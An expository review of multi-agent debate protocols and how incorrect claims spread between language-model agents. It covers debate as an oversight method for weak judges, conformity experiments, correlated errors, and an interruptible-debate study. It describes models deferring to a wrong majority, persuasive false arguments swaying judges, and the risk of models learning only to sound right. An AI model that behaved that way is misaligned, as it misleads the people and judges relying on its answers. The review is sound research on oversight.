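# Protocols for multi-agent debate that limit the spread of incorrect claims

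## What AI debate is and where a protocol can stop an error

In AI debate, several language models argue about a question in writing, and a fixed procedure turns the argument into an answer. Researchers use the term for two kinds of procedure. Consensus debate is used to get better answers out of existing models. The models read each other's answers, revise their own, and settle the result by agreement or vote. Judged debate is used to help a person or a weaker model check the work of a model that knows more. The models argue before a separate judge, human or model, who decides the answer.

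The protocol is the set of rules for the exchange. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing designs by who takes part, how they interact and how they reach agreement. The rules of interaction matter most for errors, because debaters usually work from a shared transcript that all of them can read and build on. A wrong claim that enters the transcript early can become a premise for everything that follows.

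As an illustration, suppose three models have to estimate the cost of a fence that is 100 metres long and has a post every 10 metres, including both ends. One model starts with "each 10-metre interval has one post" and concludes that the fence needs 10 posts, when it needs 11. It then writes a page of calculations, with 10 holes, 20 bags of concrete, 10 hours of digging, delivery and a total. The opening claim is the only mistake. The multiplication is correct, and the fence does have 10 panels between its posts, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will not find the error.

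### Consensus debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that much later work has followed. Several copies of a model first answer the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. All the agents revise in parallel, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. In the formal version in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), each agent's message in round *t* depends on the question and all the agents' messages from round *t* − 1, including its own. After the last round, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

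The disclosure unit, the amount of text revealed before others may react, is a whole message. In the fence debate, the other two agents would therefore receive the false sentence and the page of costings together.

In one example from Du and colleagues, debate corrects an agent's error. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and two agents must find the total number of gems. One agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The other answered 595, which is correct. After reading that solution, the first agent corrected its ruby count to 140 but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. In the next round it answered 595. The correction relied on the other agent's solution, which happened to be correct. Du and colleagues describe their agents as "agreeable", and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and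 better final answers.

In Du and colleagues' tests, debate among three ChatGPT-based agents over two rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on grade-school word problems from 77.0% to 85.0%. But debate also gives the system extra attempts at the question, which help by themselves. The natural control is a majority vote, in which the same number of agents answer without seeing each other's responses and the most common answer wins. The vote scored 69.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on word problems, behind debate on both. Du and colleagues reported no vote for their factual tasks.

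In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) treated the vote as a debate with zero rounds and found that it outperformed several debate designs in tests with five agents on seven benchmarks.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72% | 62% |
| Best debate design | 74% | 70% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 77% | 72% |

These results partly conflict with the 2023 ones. On arithmetic, voting raised accuracy by two points for Du and colleagues' agents, but from 81% to 99% for Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents. Different models and more voters may explain part of that difference. But the later comparison is broader, and Wynn and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, every group of models they tried scored lower when it voted after debating than when it voted before.

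Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on a mathematical model in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. After each round, an agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it hears giving that answer. Under these assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. Some groups move towards the correct answer and others away from it, but on average debate doesn't change the agents' belief in it. The agents in this model count answers without inspecting the reasons for them, so the theorem describes debate without checking. To beat the vote, a protocol has to give correct messages more influence than wrong ones, and Choi and colleagues got improvements from interventions of this kind.

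Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common among the independent attempts, so it helps only if that answer is right. Forgetting the last post is a common mistake. If the three agents return 10, 10 and 11, the vote selects the wrong answer, 10. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes this pattern as the suppression of a correct minority.

### Judged debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for a different purpose, to train a model on tasks whose results a person cannot evaluate directly.

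1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win.

The judge is deliberately weaker than the debaters because it stands in for a person supervising a system that knows more. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about the best place to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have surveyed every destination, but it can follow one line of attack and reply until it reaches a point simple enough to settle. The scheme depends on lying being harder than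 refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues acknowledge is an empirical claim.

Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human experts and assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model rewarded for sounding right may learn only to sound right. Their judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

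A gap like that has several possible causes. The judge in a debate can compare the two sides' cases, and also hears each side attack the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates these effects with two stronger versions of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy runs one consultancy for each answer and averages the judge's scores, which corrects for a judge that tends to agree with whoever is talking. Before fine-tuning, their judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant reads the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from refutation. In their experiment double consultancy closed most of the gap, so a good part of the benefit came from hearing two cases side by side.

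In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object to a different feature of the original comparison, arguing that a consultant who must defend an answer it would never have given is an artificially weak baseline for debate. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model writes its own answer and then argues for it. This baseline is fairer for a practical question like the fence estimate, where the wrong figure comes from the model's own mistake of leaving out a post.

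### Evidence revealed one pixel at a time

In 2018, language models were too weak to test debate in words, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Irving and colleagues instead used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Both debaters saw the image, but the judge, a small image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels up to a total of four or six. The judge then compared its scores for the two claimed digits.

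OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, describes a debate game about an image of a 5. Alice argues that the digit is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where the two digits look alike. Bob responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner that most 6s do not have, and the judge decides the image is a 5.

Each debater's pixels were chosen by a search program rather than a trained model, which simulated 10,000 continuations against the judge before each choice. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The liar could try all nine false digits on each image, and the honest player got credit only if it beat all nine.

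| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar may change its digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Summaries of the experiment usually cite the rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Part of that rise comes from an easier question, since the judge working alone chose among ten digits and the judge in the committed debate chose between two. Without commitment, the judge still chose among all ten, and accuracy with six pixels rose by 15 points. Commitment also helps because a liar who has named a digit cannot switch to whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels favour.

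Moving second also helped. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar moved first. A player has an advantage when it can see a piece of evidence before answering it, and revealing evidence in smaller units creates more chances to do this. The rules also made some lies harder to refute. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only the bright pixels of a digit. An honest player could not show a dark patch where an 8 would have a stroke.

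The game leaves out the hardest part of the fence problem, which is that a debater can make a false statement, such as "each 10-metre interval has one post". Players who reveal pixels can mislead only by choosing which ones to show. OpenAI tried an informal game closer to the fence problem, in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything, but each could reveal one pixel that was guaranteed to be accurate. If Alice lied about the colour of a spot, Bob could reveal that pixel to expose the lie. If he didn't, he in effect conceded the point. The honest player tended to win, though nobody ran a formal study.

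The 2018 experiment also had no consultant and used random pixels as its control, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from opposition and how much from choosing pixels well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Kovařík with using debate to train an image classifier. The LessWrong post *my personal research agenda version 1* compares debate with consultancy on MNIST. An asymmetric form of debate recovered about 95% of the reference accuracy and consultancy about 90%, but this is weak evidence because the results cover only training images.

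Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested debate on photographs, diagrams and college-level questions. Two models that could see the image argued for two rounds before a text-only judge, which read their descriptions of the image and their arguments. Each model defended its own answer. For the weakest of the four models tested, accuracy on the disputed questions was 30.7% alone, 46.5% with consultancy and 59.3% with debate. For the strongest, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so debate was barely better than consultancy. Debates took place only where two models disagreed, so they could not catch an error that both models made.

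### Five places to stop the eleventh post from going missing

An intervention point is a moment when the protocol lets a participant, a checker or the judge act on a claim before later arguments rely on it. The fence debate has five possible intervention points.

1. During a statement. If the agent reveals its estimate a sentence at a time, a listener can object straight after "each 10-metre interval has one post", when there is no costing to undo. This is an interruption, a change of speaker while the current speaker still has unrevealed text. It carries a risk, since the next sentence might have been "plus one at the far end".

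2. Before a claim is reused. The agent finishes its message, but a checker tests "10 posts" before the other agents may calculate with it. The author's total is still wrong; the error just goes no further.

3. Between rounds. The opening answers are in and nobody has revised. If they read 10, 11 and 11, the disagreement itself marks the post count as the thing to check, and one round later it may be gone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) puts the failure of late checking this way: "the debate got to the disagreement first."

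4. When a claim is split. An opponent asks the agent to break its estimate into subclaims, smaller claims that someone can check separately. "The fence has ten intervals" is true. "Each interval has one post" fails on the smallest possible case, a 10-metre fence, which has one interval and two posts.

5. Before the verdict. A critic, a model that examines another model's answer and tells the judge whether and why it is wrong, reads the finished estimate. By now the number 10 sits behind the holes, the concrete, the digging and the total, and the critic has to trace them all back to one sentence. If it misses that sentence and the judge approves the estimate, the result is a false acceptance: a verdict that a wrong answer is right.

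## How a wrong claim spreads from one agent to the others

A round of consensus debate moves accuracy in two directions at once. Some agents with a wrong answer read a correct one and adopt it, and some agents with the correct answer read a wrong one and adopt that. Three numbers determine the result:

- *p*, the share of agents that are right before the round
- *a*, the correction rate, which is the chance that a wrong agent switches to the correct answer
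- *b*, the misleading rate, which is the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one

After the round, the share of right agents is *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. The round therefore helps only when (1 − *p*)*a* is greater than *pb*.

Suppose that 60 of 100 agents have counted the fence posts correctly before a round of debate. With a correction rate of 20%, 8 of the 40 wrong agents switch to the right count. If the misleading rate is 10%, 6 of the 60 right agents switch to a wrong count, and accuracy rises to 62%. If it is 15%, 9 switch and accuracy falls to 59%. Accuracy stays at 60% when the misleading rate is about 13.3%.

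When more agents start out right, the misleading rate must be lower for a round to help, because there are fewer wrong agents to correct and more right ones to mislead. If 90 of the 100 agents start out right, the same correction rate repairs only 2 agents, and the round does harm once the misleading rate passes 2.2%.

This formula describes the average agent's accuracy, but the majority vote can get worse even when that average stays the same. For example, if three agents answer many questions and exactly two of them are right each time, the average agent is right 67% of the time and the vote is always right. If the agents then debate until they all agree, and they agree on the correct answer for two thirds of the questions, the average agent is still right 67% of the time, but the vote's accuracy drops to 67%. Before the debate, two correct agents outvoted the wrong one on every question,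 whereas afterward all three are wrong on the same questions.

Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents became less accurate at arithmetic when they debated. Their vote was right 99% of the time before any debate, 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A single agent scored 81%, so the agents probably misled each other more often than they corrected each other.

### When the two rates cancel out

Choi and colleagues' theorem, that debate alone leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, describes a debate in which agents are corrected as much as they are misled, on average. In the proof, an agent has spread a total weight of *S* over the possible answers, with a share *p* on the correct one. It hears *n* answers, which are correct with an average probability of *q*. It adds one unit of weight for each answer it hears, so its expected share on the correct answer becomes (*Sp*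 + *nq*) / (*S* + *n*), which equals *p* exactly when *q* = *p*.

Apart from agents that count answers without weighing the reasons, the theorem assumes two things:

- Each agent draws its answer at random in proportion to its weights.
- The agents it hears, itself included, are on average as likely to be right as it is (*q* = *p*). This holds for copies of one model that start with the same beliefs and all read each other.

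The last assumption fails when a group mixes weak and strong agents. A weak agent that listens to strong ones has *q* above *p* and improves, while a strong agent that listens to weak ones gets worse. Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to mixed groups by tracking a measure of the whole group's belief instead of each agent's.

They also tested a misleading rate of zero, meaning that an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for a vote without debate. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. Two practical substitutes used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time.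 These raised the accuracy of five-round debate to 75% and 76%, about the level of the vote.

### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn and colleagues counted the switches in both directions. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three and had them debate for two rounds. The questions tested common sense, exam knowledge in 57 subjects, and grade-school mathematics. Each result is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

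| Vote accuracy before → after debate | Common sense | Exam knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

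The smaller changes are within the margin of error, but some of the losses are large. Mistral was the weakest of the three models, and the group of two Llamas and one Mistral still lost seven to eight points on every test. The group with one of each model gained on two tests but finished at 63.4% on exam knowledge, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

Accuracy often kept falling as the debate went on. In both rounds, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round were less likely to keep it in the second, so the misleading rate in the formula rose. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so the size of these losses may not carry over to current models.

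### Deference to the majority

An agent can change its answer because the others agree with each other, even if it finds no fault in its own reasoning. Wynn and colleagues found that agents most often abandoned a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This may be deference, but a simpler explanation is that the agent was unsure, since a question that most agents get wrong is probably hard. Changing its answer can even be reasonable, because two independent agents of equal ability are usually more reliable than one.

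Experiments with invented peers avoid this problem because the researcher decides what the peers answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers that all made the same mistake. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials. When the prompt asked them to reason step by step first, the rate fell to 6.7%.

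The way the prompt labeled the peers also affected the rate, even though their answers were equally wrong in every case. The rate rose to 17.4% when the prompt called the peers AI assistants like the model itself. It fell to 4.2% when the prompt put them in a different, arbitrary group, such as "Group Green" when the model was in "Group Blue".

In Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such drop in models when the ally came from the same group as the majority. When a model's own group was wrong and a member of the other group gave the correct answer, the model followed its own group more often, in 21.4% of trials. A debate protocol therefore can't rely on one correct dissenter to break a false consensus.

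Newer models also defer to others. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. On average, one invented participant raised the share of trials in which the model chose that word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49, hardly more than five did. These figures are for words that the model sometimes produced unprompted; the shift was zero for words far in meaning from its own choice.

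This experiment shows which errors are likely to spread. It doesn't measure how often models abandon a correct answer, because several words can fit a sentence and switching between them is not a mistake. A claim that the fence needs 40 posts would probably convince nobody, but a claim that it needs 10 is close enough to the right answer for a model to adopt it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model further than one large step.

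An early majority can also determine a group's final opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups that settled on an opinion they would not have reached from an even split, though only with some models and some pairs of opinions. Using more advanced models may not solve the problem. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), they had a stronger tendency to follow the majority than less advanced models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

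Prompting agents to prioritise correct answers does not seem to help. Wynn and colleagues tried a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer and told the agents to maximise it. The agents switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as they did without the prompt, and in many cases more often.

### One agent reads a false passage

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied how a single false source affects a debate in which no agent is trying to deceive the others. They gave some agents a short passage that supported a wrong answer, just as a web search might return a page with an error. The agents had no warning that the passage could be false.

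The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions tested common sense, moral judgment and factual knowledge. For an agent working alone, a false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered it by 6 points at most. For the debates, the researchers kept only passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading. These do more damage than the average false passage, so the debates tested a worse-than-average case.

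In each debate, three copies of a model talked for up to five turns, and zero, one, two or all three of them had read the false passage. The researchers compared two ways of settling the answer:

- Voting: the agents voted anonymously after the third turn. A tie extended the debate, and a tie after the fifth turn counted as wrong.
- Last speaker: the answer was whatever the last agent to speak believed at the end. Becker and colleagues call this rule consensus.

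For every debate, Becker and colleagues also ran three independent copies of the model, gave the false passage to as many of them as in the debate, and took a majority vote. Any difference between the debate's answer and the vote must come from the discussion.

| Agents that read the false passage | Debate compared with the independent vote |
|---|---|
| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
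| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral judgment under voting |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better under voting and 29 under the last-speaker rule, but not for every model and task |

When one agent has read a misleading passage, a debate often still reaches the right answer. This doesn't show that debate is robust, because a vote without discussion does at least as well: the two agents that never read the passage outvote the one that did. On moral questions, discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others, and the result got worse.

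The pattern in the table matches the break-even condition. When most agents are wrong, discussion has more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to lose. But it doesn't correct every error. When all three agents had read the passage, the debate ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not. Llama gained less from discussion than the other two models, and on common-sense questions it did worse than the independent vote even when most of its copies were misinformed.

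The better decision rule also depended on how many agents were misinformed. With one misinformed agent, voting beat the last-speaker rule by 6 to 13 points on moral judgment, and for GPT-OSS on common sense as well, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last. With three, the last-speaker rule matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points. A designer who doesn't know how many agents are misinformed can't tell in advance which rule to choose.

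Becker and colleagues tested two remedies. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 under the last-speaker rule. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in the cases where the other two did not already outvote that agent. Under voting, it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true or absent.

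The second remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers and never raised accuracy. For two of the models, it lowered accuracy on moral judgment by 7 and 8 points. Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier listed these claims after the agents had stated their solutions. The warning sentence was in the prompt from the start, so it could affect how agents read the passage before they based any arguments on it.

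### Long and confident explanations

A wrong claim may spread because the agent making it argues well. In the fence debate, a full page of costings makes "10 posts" look like the result of careful work. Wynn and colleagues cite evidence for this explanation in judged debate. In an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025), one agent gave a true answer calmly, another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion, and the model acting as judge often chose the false one.

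The evidence from consensus debate is weaker. Becker and colleagues wrote their false passages in eight styles, including propaganda, rumour and satire. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third, and longer passages were no more harmful than short ones. However, they varied the text an agent read, not the arguments agents made to each other.

They also measured how often an uninformed agent switched to the answer of an agent it disagreed with. It switched to the misinformed agent's answer no more often than to any other agent's. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent, so its peers had many more chances to switch to its answer.

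A peer's answer can sway a model even without an explanation. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou gave models only a list of answers, with no arguments, and the models still moved by an average of 49 points when ten participants agreed on a word that the models sometimes produced themselves. Shorter or more modest messages may help a judge, but much of the influence of a peer's answer would remain.

### Errors that several models share

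Deference can spread an error only when at least one agent is wrong and another is right. Errors that all the agents make before reading each other's answers are harder for debate to correct, because no agent disagrees and so none looks for the mistake.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing weak agents with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

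*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine models in the study had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6 independent judges.

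Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether discussion can fix this. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the human reviews. A single model agreed with human reviewers as much as another human did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

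The models then went through the rest of the review process, with an author reply, a discussion among reviewers and a final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a test of the final decision, all nine models disagreed with the conference's actual decision on the same 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by AI models, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

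Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. This is a serious result for debate because these remedies are the usual suggestions for improving it.

The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who also make mistakes. A model that raised a valid concern no human had noticed got no credit for it in the main count of missed weaknesses. The panel may therefore be better than its scores. That would not explain why the models' errors were so much more alike than the humans', or why discussion did not make them less alike.

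### What this means for relying on peers

Shared errors affect both sides of the break-even condition. They lower the correction rate because a wrong agent is less likely to meet a correct one, and they raise the misleading rate because a correct agent is more likely to face a majority that agrees on the same wrong answer.

Designers of a protocol that relies on peers therefore need to know how often a peer catches errors the author has actually made, because the peer's general accuracy can be misleading. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing the mistake in the fence estimate. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 40% of the time if they share the same blind spot, in which case the second and third reviews add nothing.

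Agreement is also stronger evidence before a debate than after it. Three agents that separately count 11 posts provide some evidence for 11. If two of them arrived at 11 after reading the third's answer, they may have added no evidence. Agents can also agree on an answer for reasons that contradict each other. A protocol should record each agent's first answer before showing it the other agents' answers. The recorded answers preserve any early disagreement and provide an independent vote as the baseline that debate has to beat.

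Becker and colleagues' results support acting early, before agents have committed to an answer. A protocol can do this by warning agents about their sources, hiding suspect messages, or controlling who speaks last. None of these measures helps with a mistake that every agent makes independently. To catch that, the protocol needs evidence other than another model's opinion, such as a calculation, a source document or a test case. For example, a drawing of the fence will show the post missing from the fence estimate, whereas three more copies of a model that assumes one post per interval will approve the estimate.

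## Revealing an argument one sentence at a time so that listeners can interrupt

Agents can stop a wrong claim earliest while the agent making it is still speaking. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) had agents reveal their messages one sentence at a time instead of all at once, and let the other agents interrupt after each sentence. The aim is to correct a false opening sentence before the speaker adds a long explanation to it.

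### How the protocol works

1. Initial answers. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reason. A program puts all the answers and reasons into every agent's prompt.
2. Action plans. At each turn, every agent that is not speaking writes a short plan with five fields: its thoughts on the debate so far, an action, an urgency score from 0 to 9, the purpose of the action, and the answer it currently favours. The action is "listen" or "interrupt" if someone is speaking, and "listen" or "speak" if nobody is.
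3. Choice of speaker. Among the agents that asked to speak or interrupt, the one with the highest urgency gets the floor. The program breaks ties at random.
4. Silent turns. If nobody is speaking and nobody asks to, the turn passes in silence and the agents update their plans.
5. Disclosure. The chosen agent writes its whole statement at once. The program splits it into sentences, holds them in a queue and reveals one per turn. The listeners write new plans after each sentence.
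6. Interruption. If a listener takes the floor while sentences remain in the queue, the program deletes them.
7. Final vote. The debate ends when the revealed text reaches 500 tokens, a few hundred words. The answers in the agents' latest plans count as votes, and the majority wins.

Only revealed text counts towards the 500 tokens. Kimura and colleagues reason that public text takes up every participant's attention, while a private plan takes up only its author's.

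The prompt gives agents three reasons to raise their urgency: they can correct an error in the latest sentence, little of the budget is left and they have something essential to add, or their answer differs from that of the apparent majority. They should keep listening if the rest of the statement might resolve their objection. The rule about the majority favours dissenters whether or not they are right. Among three agents, it gives priority to a correct agent when the other two share an error, but also to an incorrect agent when the other two are right.

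The agents assign their own urgency scores, and nobody checked how well the scores correspond to real errors. A designer could instead train a model to decide when to interrupt, as in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026).

### The fence debate with interruptions

Suppose agents A and B initially answer that a fence needs 10 posts, and agent C answers 11. A asks to speak with an urgency of 6 and gets the floor. It writes five sentences arguing that each 10-metre interval has one post, so the fence needs 10 posts, which need 10 holes, which need 20 bags of concrete and 10 hours of digging. The other agents see only the first sentence, about the intervals.

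B and C now write their plans. B agrees with A and chooses to listen, with an urgency of 1. C notes that a single interval has a post at each end, chooses to interrupt with an urgency of 8, and records 11 as its answer. C gets the next turn to speak, and the program deletes A's other four sentences. C's statement also appears one sentence at a time, so A could interrupt it. If C persuades B and neither changes its mind again, the group returns 11.

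The same rule can delete a good argument. If A interrupted C halfway through its explanation, the program would delete the rest of it.

The protocol also doesn't keep the false claim out of the shared transcript. A's initial reason, that each interval has one post, was in every agent's prompt before anyone spoke. Interrupting A only stops it from repeating the claim and adding the costings.

### The test on 1,000 questions

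Kimura and colleagues used three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects. To get debates between right and wrong answers, they had the model answer each question five times and kept only questions that it got right at least twice and wrong at least twice. They then gave the three agents three of the five answers, with the reasons for them. Every protocol started from the same answers on the same 1,000 questions.

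They compared three protocols, each with the 500-token limit:

- Fixed order: the agents take turns in a set order and post whole messages.
- Dynamic order: the most urgent agent speaks next, but still posts a whole message that nobody can interrupt.
- Interruptible: the full procedure described above.

| Final accuracy | Two agents wrong at the start | One agent wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
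| Fixed order | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Dynamic order | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Interruptible | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The interruptible protocol beat dynamic order by 5.8 points when two agents started wrong and by 5.4 points when one did. Kimura and colleagues give no margins of error, but a standard calculation for samples of 1,000 gives about 4.4 and 3.7 points. The leads are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the true advantage could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 10. These margins account only for the choice of questions, and a different model could give a different result.

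According to the answers that agents recorded in their plans, an agent that started right while the other two started wrong kept its answer about 85% of the time under both dynamic order and the interruptible protocol, compared with about 70% under fixed order. The interruptible protocol performed best because it corrected more of the wrong agents, about 40% instead of 30%.

When only one agent started wrong, dynamic order and the interruptible protocol both corrected it about 40% of the time. The interruptible protocol did better in this setting because agents that started right stayed right in 86% to 90% of cases, compared with about 80% under dynamic order.

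When one agent starts out wrong, an interruptible debate raises the average agent's accuracy from 67% to about 72% but lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from 100% to 79.2%.

### Would a vote before the debate have done better?

Kimura and colleagues compare three ways of debating, but they do not compare them with voting on the initial answers without a debate. The following calculation, which is not theirs, uses their figures to make that comparison.

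When two of the three agents start with the right answer, a vote on the initial answers is always right, and every debate protocol in the table does worse. When two agents start with the same wrong answer, the vote is always wrong, and every protocol does better. If *m* is the share of disagreements that begin with a right majority, the vote scores *m* overall and the interruptible protocol scores 0.792*m* + 0.495(1 − *m*). The interruptible protocol therefore scores higher only if *m* is below 0.495 / 0.703, or about 70%.

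| Protocol | Beats the initial vote if the share of disagreements that start with a right majority is below |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | 54.3% |
| Dynamic order | 62.5% |
| Interruptible | 70.4% |

On Kimura and colleagues' questions, the interruptible protocol would probably score higher than the vote. They stored five answers to each question, of which two or three were correct. Drawing three of the five at random produces a correct majority 30% of the time if two are correct, and 70% of the time if three are. The vote would therefore score between 30% and 70%. If half of the debates started with a correct majority, the vote would score 50% and the interruptible protocol 64%.

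But these are questions on which the model's answers are close to a coin toss, where a vote is weakest. If each of three independent agents is right with probability *p*, the majority in a two-to-one split is also right with probability *p*. This is because a split with a right majority has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), one with a right minority has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and dividing the first by their sum gives *p*. So the interruptible protocol should help on questions where the agents disagree and each is right less than about 70% of the time. On questions where the agents are more reliable than that, a designer should use the vote instead of the debate.

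The 70% threshold assumes that when two agents are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer. If they chose different ones, a random choice would settle the three-way tie correctly one time in three. If this happened in 40% of debates with two wrong agents, the threshold would drop to about 63%. The threshold also assumes that the protocol's 79.2% accuracy, measured on questions the model finds hard, applies to easier ones. A correct majority might survive a debate more often on easier questions, which would raise the threshold.

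The gain over all questions would be smaller, because agents often agree from the start. If they disagree on 30% of questions, and the majority is initially correct in 60% of those disagreements, the interruptible protocol would beat the vote by 7 points on the disputed questions and by about 2 points overall, assuming debate doesn't change unanimous answers.

Results on ordinary questions fit this pattern. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on two MMLU subjects, using whole messages and two rounds of debate. In professional medicine, a single agent scored 74%, the vote 82.0% and debate 78.7%. In formal logic, a single agent scored 38%, the vote 51.6% and debate 52.4%, so the vote and debate practically tied.

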